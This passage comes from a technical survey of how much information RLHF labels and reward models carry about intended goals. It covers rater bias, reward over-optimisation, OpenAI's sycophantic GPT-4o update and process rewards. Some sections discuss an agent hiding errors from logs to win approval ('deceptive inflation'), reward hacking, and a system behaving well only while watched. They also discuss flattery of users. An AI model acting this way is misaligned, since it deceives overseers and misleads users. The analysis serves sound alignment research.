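The raw bit count keeps rising because each label adds 0.47 bits of random error. Ten labels are enough to reveal the judgement with near certainty. But the judgement carries only 0.28 bits about the goal, so by the data-processing inequality no number of labels can carry more. The observer's confidence in the majority's answer therefore levels off at 80%. Someone who mistook the hundred labels for independent evidence would be almost certain of that answer, but would still be wrong 20% of the time.

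If the raters instead form their judgements independently, each label is still right 74% of the time, but a majority vote of 101 raters would be wrong less than once in a million pairs.

Real datasets fall somewhere between these extremes. Developers rarely buy a hundred labels for one pair. They spread the labels over many pairs, and training the reward model averages across them. Over thousands of similar pairs, the raters' random errors cancel out, but a bias they share, such as a preference for confident answers, remains.

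### What raters reward in practice

Movva and colleagues developed a method for finding the habits that raters share without guessing them in advance. They convert each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks such lists into a few recognisable components, then finds 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

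| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 |
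| Reddit | informal language or slang | +7 |

These are correlations, so the named feature may not be what influenced the raters. A reward model can still learn the feature, because it learns whatever predicts the labels.

The datasets contradict each other on whether a model should refuse toxic requests. Visitors to LMArena, a public website where people vote on anonymous answers, vote strongly against refusals, and Movva and colleagues found that many of these votes favoured an unsafe answer over a correct refusal of a toxic request. Raters in HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, prefer the answer that deflects such requests. Arena voters may be reporting exactly what they want, so whether their labels are errors depends on whose goal the model is meant to serve. If a developer mixes two datasets with equal and opposite preferences and discards the record of where each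 label came from, the labels carry no information about which preference is right.

The sustainability result shows a different kind of failure. Three quarters of the raters in Community Alignment described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmental concerns probably does not explain it. The answers that mentioned sustainability seem to have lost because it had nothing to do with the question. Each label may have been right about its own pair, but a reward model trained on them could learn to penalize sustainability in general, even where it matters. In the first section's terms, these labels carry information about the goal G in each case, but a learner that overgeneralizes from them will be wrong about the full objective Θ.

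*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found, reassuringly, that length, sentiment and politeness each had only a limited influence on raters' choices in the data it analyses. The answers raters chose averaged 956 characters, and the ones they rejected averaged 940.

A model can learn a bias from many labels even when the bias is barely detectable in any one of them. If the 19-point advantage of formatting means that the formatted answer wins 59.5% of the time, then knowing which answer is formatted supplies only about 0.03 bits about a label. But 1,000 labels with this bias would leave no reasonable doubt about its direction, while their random errors would largely cancel.

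A reward model trained on the original Arena votes picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of cases on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a standard test where random choice would score 25%. Movva and colleagues then reversed up to 1,000 labels on which the anti-refusal feature was strongest, and the score rose to 46.2% without a significant loss on other skills. The votes were informative about safety to anyone who knew to reverse them, like the verdicts of an inverted verifier.

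Some apparent random error reflects real differences in taste. In Community Alignment, most raters dislike paragraphs used in place of bulleted lists, but an estimated 18% prefer them. A model that assumes all raters have the same preferences will treat these labels as noise. Movva and colleagues estimated this one preference separately for each rater, using up to 16 of that rater's conversations. This slightly improved predictions of the rater's other choices, by up to 1.1 points.

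Raters can also differ in how much they know. RLHF usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(value of B − value of A))

so choices become more consistent as the difference in value grows. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper from 2024, adjusts this model for how closely a rater's choice is likely to match the rater's true preference. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted model gave more weight to factual accuracy than standard methods did. Like the corrections for noisy verifiers, this makes better use of the labels without adding information to them, and it requires knowing where the raters are weak.

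### Raters who see only part of the work

Even careful experts make the same errors if they all lack the same facts. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), by Leon Lang and co-authors, proves theorems about what happens when raters judge an AI agent from incomplete observations. In one example, an agent installs software and the rater sees only a log. The agent can divert error messages away from the log, so an empty log may mean that nothing went wrong or that the agent hid an error.

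The rater in this model is otherwise ideal. From the observation O(s) of a course of events s, the rater forms a belief B about what might have happened and judges the observation by its expected value. With unlimited labels, a standard algorithm can determine how often raters prefer each observation to each other one, and can work backwards through the Bradley-Terry formula to the values behind the choices. All random error has then gone. What the algorithm learns, up to a constant, is

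learned value of s = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × true value of s′

where the sum runs over everything the rater thinks might have happened. Two courses of events that look the same to the rater always get the same learned value.

Suppose a clean installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0, and the rater suspects that 20% of empty logs hide an error. The rater then gives every empty log a score of 0.8 and every log with a visible error a score of 0. An agent that fails therefore scores higher by hiding the failure, unless the rater is certain that every empty log hides an error. Even a million more labels on empty logs would provide no information about which installations worked.

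Lang and co-authors divide the rater's mistakes into overestimation, the average amount by which the rater's estimate exceeds the true value, and underestimation, the average amount by which it falls short. The rater's average estimate exceeds the average true value by overestimation minus underestimation. The agent that looks best to the rater has an average estimate at least as high as the truly best agent's, and an average true value no higher. Unless one agent is best on both counts, estimate minus true value must therefore be larger for the agent that looks best, so that agent must cause more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

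The paper calls an increase in overestimation "deceptive inflation", and it does not require any intention to deceive. A decrease in underestimation means the rater is better informed about the agent's good work. It becomes a failure, which the paper calls "overjustification", when the agent sacrifices real value to inform the rater, for example by slowing down a job to print reassuring messages.

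Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, explore whether a developer could interpret the labels better by working out what the raters believed. They recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was merely between the ball and the camera. If the developer knows that the raters believed the hand had grasped the ball, their approval is evidence that grasping is good, and training can then reward grasping.

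In their model, people care about features of an outcome, each with a fixed value. The outcome's true value is the sum of the features' values, weighted by how strongly each feature is present. The rater's score is the same sum, weighted by how strongly the rater believes each feature is present. A developer who knows the scores and the beliefs can try to solve for the features' values.

Whether the equations have a unique solution depends on how varied the raters' beliefs are. Suppose the features are "the program works" and "the program is easy to maintain", and raters always believe the two are present to the same degree. Their scores then determine only the sum of the two features' values. Values of 3 and 1 fit the labels as well as values of 1 and 3, but they give different scores to a program that works and is hard to maintain. More labels of this kind can't resolve the ambiguity, but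 a single observation can if raters believe that it shows one feature without the other and their score for it is known exactly. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if linear combinations of the raters' beliefs cover every combination of features that can actually occur.

The result is purely theoretical, and its main condition is hard to meet because nobody has a complete list of the features people care about or an exact account of what raters believe about each. Lang and Forré therefore relax the condition to require only a substitute model that can represent every set of values and scores the true model allows. They suggest building the substitute from the internal representations of large AI models, but leave testing this to others.

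### When more labels cannot lower the error

Cao argues that human feedback in general has a floor of this kind. The first section gave the floor in its simplest form. The full version, with capacity in bits, is:

expected loss ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + 1) ÷ log₂ M)

M is the number of possible goals. Each goal has an action whose loss under that goal is at most ε, and an action meant for any other goal loses at least ε + Δ. C is the capacity of the channel from goal to label, which Cao defines as the smaller of the capacities of its two stages, averaged over contexts. The proof treats choosing an action as identifying a goal, because a learner that reliably chose low-loss actions would reveal which goal was correct. Fano's inequality limits how often anyone can identify the correct goal with only C bits.

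The 60% floor from the first section applies to 1,024 goals, 3 bits and a loss of either 0 or 1. The true error may be far higher. If the 3 bits narrow 1,024 equally likely goals down to 128, the learner can only guess among those and will be wrong more than 99% of the time. The floor also depends on the set-up, and it can be very low if partial success counts. Suppose the goal is one of the 720 possible rankings of six items and the loss is the share of pairs in the wrong order. Two rankings may differ on only one of the 15 pairs, so Δ is 1/15 and 3 bits give a floor of 3.9%.

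Cao's claim that more labels cannot lower the floor depends on holding the capacity fixed. The formula omits the number of labels because the learner in the underlying definition acts on a single signal. Three labels of 3 bits each, with independent errors, could bring the floor to zero. We could treat the whole dataset as one signal, but its capacity would then normally grow with the number of labels, so holding it fixed assumes the conclusion.

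The same preprint never models repeated labels on one unchanging goal, even in its upper bound on error. In that bound, information adds up over m samples, to as much as m × C when the context reveals nothing about the goal. But each sample has a newly drawn goal, so the total is information about m separate goals.

The claim does hold if the information is lost in a judgement that all the labels share. If that judgement contains 3 bits about the goal, the floor stays at 60% even with a thousand labels. So Cao's conclusion is correct for systematic error but not for random error, and a developer cannot use the bound to determine which kind a dataset contains.

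Cao also uses the model to interpret sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell people what they want to hear. In this interpretation, once training has extracted the available information about the goal, it can only fit the regular behaviour of the channel, including the raters' biases. This is plausible, but the preprint doesn't test it, and its mathematics doesn't show that training extracts the useful information first.

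### The dispute over biased ratings

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, gives systematic rater error as point 20 in his list of reasons. He argues that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best explanation of their ratings also predicts the errors. A system that learned this explanation perfectly could predict which outcomes get undeservedly high ratings, and in his view people would die if it then maximised the ratings perfectly.

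Neural networks tolerate a great deal of bad data. They can learn to recognise handwritten digits from a dataset with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. If the noisy labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, each label has about 3.3 raw bits but only 0.013 bits about the digit in the picture. One could therefore object that biased ratings should cause a small drop in performance rather than a catastrophe.

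The result of the digits experiment depends on the correct label being more common than any particular wrong one. When the noise is spread evenly, the right digit appears on about 14% of labels and each wrong digit on about 10%, so the network learns the right one given enough examples. If most people labelled a certain style of 7 as a 1, the network would learn to call it a 1, and more data would only reinforce the error. Robustness to random error is therefore not evidence of robustness to the errors Yudkowsky describes.

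It still doesn't follow that such errors are lethal. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue with John Wentworth, Eli Tyre asks why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic. Wentworth agrees that it needn't be, provided it is approximately right everywhere. But he worries that human ratings are very far from what people want in some situations, and that a capable system would seek those situations out. As evidence, he points out that people often misjudge what makes them happy. For example, waiting in line may take up 95% of a day at a theme park but only about 30% of the memories.

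The two also disagree about what the system would learn. Tyre suggests that a trillion examples of happy people might specify the concept well enough, even if borderline cases stay unclear. Wentworth expects an AI to form a roughly human concept of happiness even without labels. He doubts that training would make it pursue that concept, because a system that pursues ratings earns more reward wherever happiness and ratings diverge.

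Tyre objects that raters would heavily penalise a system for seizing control of the rating process if they saw it do so in a simulation. He adds that the system might learn simple rules, such as not harming people, before it understood how its training worked. Wentworth answers that a system with a good model of its training would behave well in the simulation because it would know the real raters were watching, and could reason differently once it had the chance to control them. Tyre finds this argument reasonable but is unsure how far to trust it. He notes that GPT-4 was already fairly general and may have worked more like a collection of overlapping rules of thumb than like a planner with a single goal.

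Wentworth concedes that point 20 covers what happens if a system optimises hard for human ratings, but not whether training on ratings produces such a system. The experiments on preference data support the premise that raters make systematic errors, and the Arena reward model shows that these errors can reverse a model's preferences in one area. Neither shows that a trained model will pursue ratings for their own sake.

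The regularity of the errors also helps developers. An error that is simple enough for an AI to learn may be simple enough for a developer to find and reverse, as happened with the votes against refusals. But someone first has to recognise the error, and in the case of the empty log, nobody can do that without information that the raters never had.

Tyre finally asks whether omniscient raters would solve the problem. Wentworth replies that they would remove the pressure to pursue ratings at the expense of happiness, but would not determine which of the two the system learned to want. If ratings and happiness matched perfectly throughout training, a system that wanted happy people and one that wanted high ratings would earn identical rewards, yet they could behave very differently in new situations. Each perfect label would carry a full bit about which of two outcomes is better, but no information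 about which goal the system had acquired. That would depend on other things, such as which goal is simpler for the network to learn.

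## Learned reward models and user ratings under heavy optimisation

Few developers could pay people to judge every output of a model in training, so they train a reward model on a limited set of preference labels and use it to score millions of new outputs. Those scores contain no information about the intended objective beyond what the labels and the reward model's earlier training supplied. How informative each score is depends on which outputs the reward model is scoring, and those outputs change during training.

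### How selection uses up information

Suppose a reward model's score is an output's true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table compares all outputs with the 1% that score highest.

| | All outputs | Top 1% by score |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of score and true value | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Bits about true value | 0.50 | 0.07 |
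| Raw bits, with scores rounded to two decimals | 9.2 | 7.0 |
| Average true value | 0 | 1.9 |
| Average error | 0 | 1.9 |

Among the top outputs, the score loses more than 85% of its information about true value but only about a quarter of its raw bits. This happens because the top scores lie close together, with a standard deviation of 0.44 compared with 1.41 over all outputs, while the error is still large enough to hide such small differences.

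Selection also favours outputs that the reward model overrates. An output can reach the top 1% by being good, overrated or both, and in this example the two contribute equally. So the reward model's error, which averages zero over all outputs, averages 1.9 among the selected ones.

A reward model gives the same output the same score every time, so its error on that output is permanent. If a phrase scores half a point too high, training makes the phrase more common. Errors that looked random across outputs can lead to reward hacking in this way, even if the original labels were unbiased.

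Selection still raises the average true value to 1.9, although it would rise to 2.7 if the developer could select on true value directly. But the score is little help in choosing again among the winners.

The drop in correlation depends on how the developer optimises. An idealised form of reinforcement learning multiplies each output's probability by an exponential function of its score instead of discarding outputs that score below a cut-off. With normal distributions, this raises the average score without narrowing the spread of scores, so the correlation would stay at 0.71. The average error would still rise as fast as the average true value.

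Measurements on trained systems show a milder loss. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) compared the proxy rewards used in training with the true rewards in four simulated environments. The correlation between them was lower for the trained model than for an early version of it, but still high. Reward hacking occurred despite significant positive correlation, and the correlation was negative in only one environment.

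*Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore defines a proxy by its correlation with true reward under a base policy, the behaviour before optimisation. For example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. The paper defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy in a way that leaves true reward lower than under the base policy.

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) makes this point about benchmarks, whose answers may differ substantially from those the language model currently writes. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which describes the test mentioned in the previous section, concludes that a high benchmark score is necessary for good RLHF training but doesn't guarantee it.

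### Heavy tails and errors that depend on quality

If true value and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of score brings half a point of true value on average, however high the score already is. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* how much this depends on the error's distribution. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Very large errors are then still rare, but much more common than under a normal distribution.

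If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the most likely explanation of an extreme score is a very large error. As the developer raises the selection threshold, the average true value of the selected outputs falls back to the average over all outputs. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

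As a simplified example, suppose one output in 1,000 triggers a fault that adds 100 points to its score regardless of its quality, and errors are otherwise as in the table. The top 1% of outputs still have an average true value of 1.7. But the top 0.1% are almost all outputs that triggered the fault, so their average true value is about 0, compared with 2.4 without the fault. Heavy-tailed errors include rare, large errors like this at every scale, so stricter selection never eliminates the problem.

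Developers often try to prevent over-optimisation by penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point. They measure the distance as KL divergence. For each output the trained model writes, they divide the trained model's probability for that output by the starting model's probability and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, or 1.44 bits. Picking the best of 100 outputs produces a divergence of about 3.6 nats.

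This penalty fails when reward errors have heavy tails. Suppose the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³. A model that raises the probability of rewards above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand gains at least 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.02 nats. Rarer and larger errors can produce the same gain with an arbitrarily small divergence. Almost all of the model's outputs are unchanged, so it is no more useful than before.

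Kwa and colleagues prove that true value grows without limit as the penalty loosens if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. They also examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Rewards for text written by a language model looked approximately normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors, though the distribution for random tokens was less clear. They searched for sequences with unusually high rewards and found none that a model could exploit without a large penalty. However, they searched only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and the result may not hold for other reward models.

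Independence is the assumption more likely to fail, and it can fail even when errors average zero at every level of quality. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and scores are exact for outputs whose true value is below −1 or above 1. Scores for the mediocre outputs in between have errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Outputs that score above 1 have an average true value of 0.74, but those that score above 4 average only 0.32. The highest scores go to mediocre outputs with large positive errors, because the reward model never overrates the excellent ones.

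Optimisation can also reduce quality below its starting point when errors in the reward depend on quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) considers a model that chooses among three answers, which are acceptable with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The model initially gives the first two answers 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The reward is 0.6 times acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious feature. If only the third answer has that feature, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the least acceptable answer has the highest reward.

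Over the model's initial outputs, reward and acceptability have a correlation of 0.82. Idealised reinforcement learning then multiplies each probability by exp(reward ÷ λ), where a smaller λ means stronger optimisation:

| Optimisation | Share of third answer | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
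| λ = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, training mostly replaces the second answer with the first, which is a real improvement. Once the second answer is almost gone, further gains in reward have to come from replacing the first answer with the third. The reward still distinguishes these two answers perfectly but ranks them in the wrong order.

Optimising an imperfect score does not always reduce true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every score, which leaves every ranking unchanged. It also describes work by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward can rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on conditions.

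### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true reward at every stage of optimisation would have required an enormous number of human labels, so they replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

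They then optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these formulas:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Gao and colleagues think ordinary noise reduces the gold score mainly through α, and that β comes mostly from the proxy's failures on outputs unlike those it was trained on. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β, where it reaches α² ÷ 4β, so halving β doubles both. They fitted the best-of-n formula on n up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it on n up to 60,000.

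Larger proxy reward models and more labels raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies performed barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't improve it, as one would expect if new labels were the main source of information.

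A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. Models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters over-optimised by similar amounts, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

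Kwa and colleagues see the decline as a sign that errors depend on true value, since independent light-tailed errors would not produce it. Outputs that exploit a reward model's errors may have features that people dislike. But heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's reward models would also explain the decline.

Similar curves have since appeared under other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where the reward came from written criteria, a medical model's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600 it had fallen, while the proxy score had climbed to 72%.

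One remedy is to collect new labels on the trained model's outputs and retrain the reward model. This restores some of the lost information because the new labels cover the kinds of output the model now produces. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that over-optimisation decreased with each round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds.

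Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given number of labels can support. They model answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The gain in average true reward from M comparisons and a KL divergence of K can then be at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The limit on M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the ceiling and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

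Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the peak gold score at each size. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

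The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. A curve based on log M explained 99.0% of the variation in the same test, and it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better when the labels were noisy. The trend persisted even when random error changed a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested human preferences or trained a model against the proxies.

In all the experiments with a gold reward model, the gold model defines the goal, so its labels contain no systematic error. The curves measure what goes wrong after the labelling step in the first section's chain, and leave out any difference between the labels and what the designers wanted. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation.

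### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User ratings of ChatGPT showed that difference. Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of how this happened.

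OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI describes this signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

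Changing the weights in a sum of rewards can reverse which answers training favours, even if each reward is useful. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point below an honest one on the primary reward and 2 points above it on user ratings. If user ratings have 0.4 times the weight of the primary reward, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points lower overall. At 0.6 times the weight, it scores 0.2 points higher and training starts to favour it, although the ratings are equally informative in both cases.

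OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good before the release, and a trial with a small number of users also went well. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The release process included no test for it. OpenAI put the users' positive response ahead of the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

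The user trial was weak evidence because it measured approval much as the new reward did. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among the measures in such trials. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained to earn thumbs-ups will do well in the trial for the same reason that it went wrong in training. A larger trial would have had the same flaw. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but the testers judged the model against OpenAI's written principles.

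By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour did not meet its expectations. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

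OpenAI has not published the reward data or the weights, so outsiders cannot calculate how much information the ratings carried about what the company wanted. They also cannot tell how much the ratings contributed to the shift, because the same update changed the handling of memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI reports no comparison run without the new reward. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift.

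The case also doesn't show that the model over-optimised in the sense of Gao's curve. Users may have always preferred agreeable answers, in which case the original ratings contained the systematic error. Or the ratings may have been a good guide to ordinary answers and failed only on the extreme flattery that training produced. The successful trial fits the first explanation better, since users still approved of the updated model. Distinguishing the two would require careful judgements of rated answers from before and after the update.

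### InfoRM and the limits of filtering

Since a reward model can latch on to irrelevant features of an answer, one possible defence is to make it discard them. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, do this with an information bottleneck. The reward model first compresses the answers X into an internal representation Z, then predicts the preference label Y from Z alone. Training seeks to maximise

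I(Z; Y) − β × I(X; Z | Y)

The first term rewards information about the label, and the second penalises whatever else Z retains about the answers, with β setting the size of the penalty. Both quantities are hard to calculate for long texts, so the method optimises an approximation. The network adds random noise to Z and is penalised when Z's distribution differs from a standard normal, which discourages it from keeping details that do not help to predict labels.

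Miao and colleagues first tested InfoRM with a gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues had done. When they trained a model against a standard reward model, its gold score eventually fell, and the decline was worse when they flipped 25% of the labels. With InfoRM, the gold score kept rising with or without the flipped labels.

The researchers then trained on real human preferences and asked GPT-4 to compare the resulting models. On helpfulness questions, the InfoRM model won 54.5% of comparisons with the standard model and lost 12.0%. Against a standard model with a KL penalty, it won 49.0% and lost 19.5%. Its advantage was smaller against stronger alternatives. Against a method that averages the parameters of several reward models, it won 30.3% and lost 29.2% on one general test set. The largest model had 7 billion parameters. The results also depend partly on how the researchers worded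 GPT-4's instructions.

The compressed representation may also help detect reward hacking. Answers that GPT-4 identified as over-optimised tended to lie far from the starting model's answers in this space. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, report the same pattern across four language models and 15 datasets. They use the share of such outliers as a warning sign and penalise the model for producing them. Both measures can only catch hacking that makes answers look unusual compared with the starting model's. If the starting model already flatters users, slightly more frequent flattery may not stand out.

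A deeper limit is that the objective measures relevance to the labels and does not include the goal G. The method can filter out random label errors, because no feature of the answers predicts them, but its objective favours keeping any bias that raters share.

The penalty may even remove features the developer wants to keep. For example, if one yes-or-no feature matches the label 74% of the time and another matches it 59.5% of the time, as formatting did in the Arena example, a network that must either keep or drop each feature keeps the first only if β is below about 0.21 and the second only if β is below about 0.03. A developer could remove the formatting bias by choosing a β between these values, but this would also remove an important safety feature that matched the labels as weakly as formatting did, for instance because it mattered in few of the pairs.

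## Rewards for every step or token

All the rewards described so far score a whole output. A mathematical solution may run to thousands of tokens, and a fail at the end doesn't show which of them were wrong. Dense feedback scores the parts of an attempt separately, so the training algorithm receives many more values. These values usually come from another neural network, so the information they carry about the intended objective depends on what that network has learned.

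### How step and token rewards work

A process reward scores each intermediate step of an attempt. The model writes a solution, software splits it into steps, for instance at each line break, and a step scorer rates each one. The scorer is usually a network trained on steps labelled as good or bad. Its rating often estimates the chance that the solution is still on course for a correct answer. Training then makes each step more or less probable according to its own rating and, in many versions, the ratings of all later steps.

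On-policy distillation gives a reward for every token. It uses a stronger model, the teacher, to train a weaker one, the student. In ordinary distillation the student imitates text that the teacher wrote, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In the on-policy version, which Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explains, the student writes the text. The teacher then processes the same text and computes how probable it would have made each token. The reward for a token is:

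reward = log p_teacher(token | text so far) − log p_student(token | text so far)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5, the reward is about +0.6 if the teacher gives it 0.9 and about −2.3 if the teacher gives it 0.05. The algorithm uses this number as the token's advantage. The average reward over text the student writes is minus the KL divergence described in the previous section, with the teacher in place of the starting model, so training pulls the student towards the teacher's behaviour.

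In one example, a student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The largest penalties fall on tokens that begin the misguided phrases. The final answer is wrong but receives no penalty, because it follows predictably from the text before it.

Thinking Machines Lab says that outcome rewards provide O(1) bits per episode, a fixed number regardless of the episode's length, while distillation provides O(N), where N is the number of tokens. In a 3,000-token episode, an outcome reward gives one verdict, worth at most 1 bit. Distillation gives 3,000 rewards, which could hold up to 48,000 raw bits if stored as 16-bit numbers. The real figure is probably far lower. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Traps and Guards* that teacher and student agree at most positions in mathematical text, so many of the rewards are close to zero.

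Distillation is fast. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the resulting model to teach the original base model. The student reached the teacher's level in under ten steps, using 50 to 100 times less compute. It came close to that level even when it made all 5,120 attempts on a single maths problem. One problem has one right answer, so nearly everything the student gained must have come from the teacher.

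The comparison leaves out the computing used to produce that teacher. Thinking Machines Lab argues that reinforcement learning uses most of its computing to search for good strategies, and that distillation skips this search once someone has found one.

### Can a trained scorer add information?

Suppose a developer trains a step scorer on a fixed set of labels, D. The scorer also has prior knowledge, B, from the text it learned to predict. Its rating of a step then depends on the step, on D and B, and perhaps on some random choices in training. For the ratings S₁ to Sₙ of the attempts X, the data-processing inequality gives:

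I(Θ; S₁, …, Sₙ | X) ≤ I(Θ; D, B | X)

Θ is the full intended objective, as before. The right-hand side does not depend on n, the number of ratings. If D consists of 10,000 yes-or-no labels, it contains at most 10,000 bits. The scorer could rate ten steps in each of a million attempts, to two decimal places, and produce up to 67 million raw bits, but all these ratings together would carry no more information about the objective than D and B did.

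The scorer's pretraining may matter more than the labels it is later trained on. A network trained on a lot of mathematics can detect errors that nobody labelled, and a weaker model can learn from its ratings.

The inequality does not account for computation. Developers can label steps without human raters by having a model complete the solution several times from each step and recording how often it reaches the answer in the key. These labels depend only on the key, the model and chance, so they contain no more information about which answer is right than the key does. They can still be useful because they save a learner with the same key from having to run those completions itself.

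People who check each step add information beyond a verdict on the final answer. Suppose half of all ten-step solutions contain an error, every error leads to a wrong answer, and the first error is equally likely to be at any step. The verdict then carries 1 bit. Marking the first error adds log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, for each faulty solution, which brings the average total to 2.7 bits per solution. Ten yes-or-no labels could carry up to ten bits, but they carry only 2.7 here if every step from the first error on is labeled incorrect, because the position of that error, if any, then determines all ten labels.

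Step checkers can also catch a right answer reached by unsound reasoning, but their labels can share errors, as other human labels can.

### Dense rewards that leave the goal unchanged

Adding up step ratings can distract a model from the goal. If a scorer rates three steps 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, ten filler steps rated 0.7 would add 7 points, compared with perhaps 1 point for a correct final answer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to give extra rewards without this effect. Their method, potential-based reward shaping, assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. For a maths solution, the state is the problem plus the steps so far. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is:

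F(s, s′) = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. With γ = 1, the extra reward is the change in potential.

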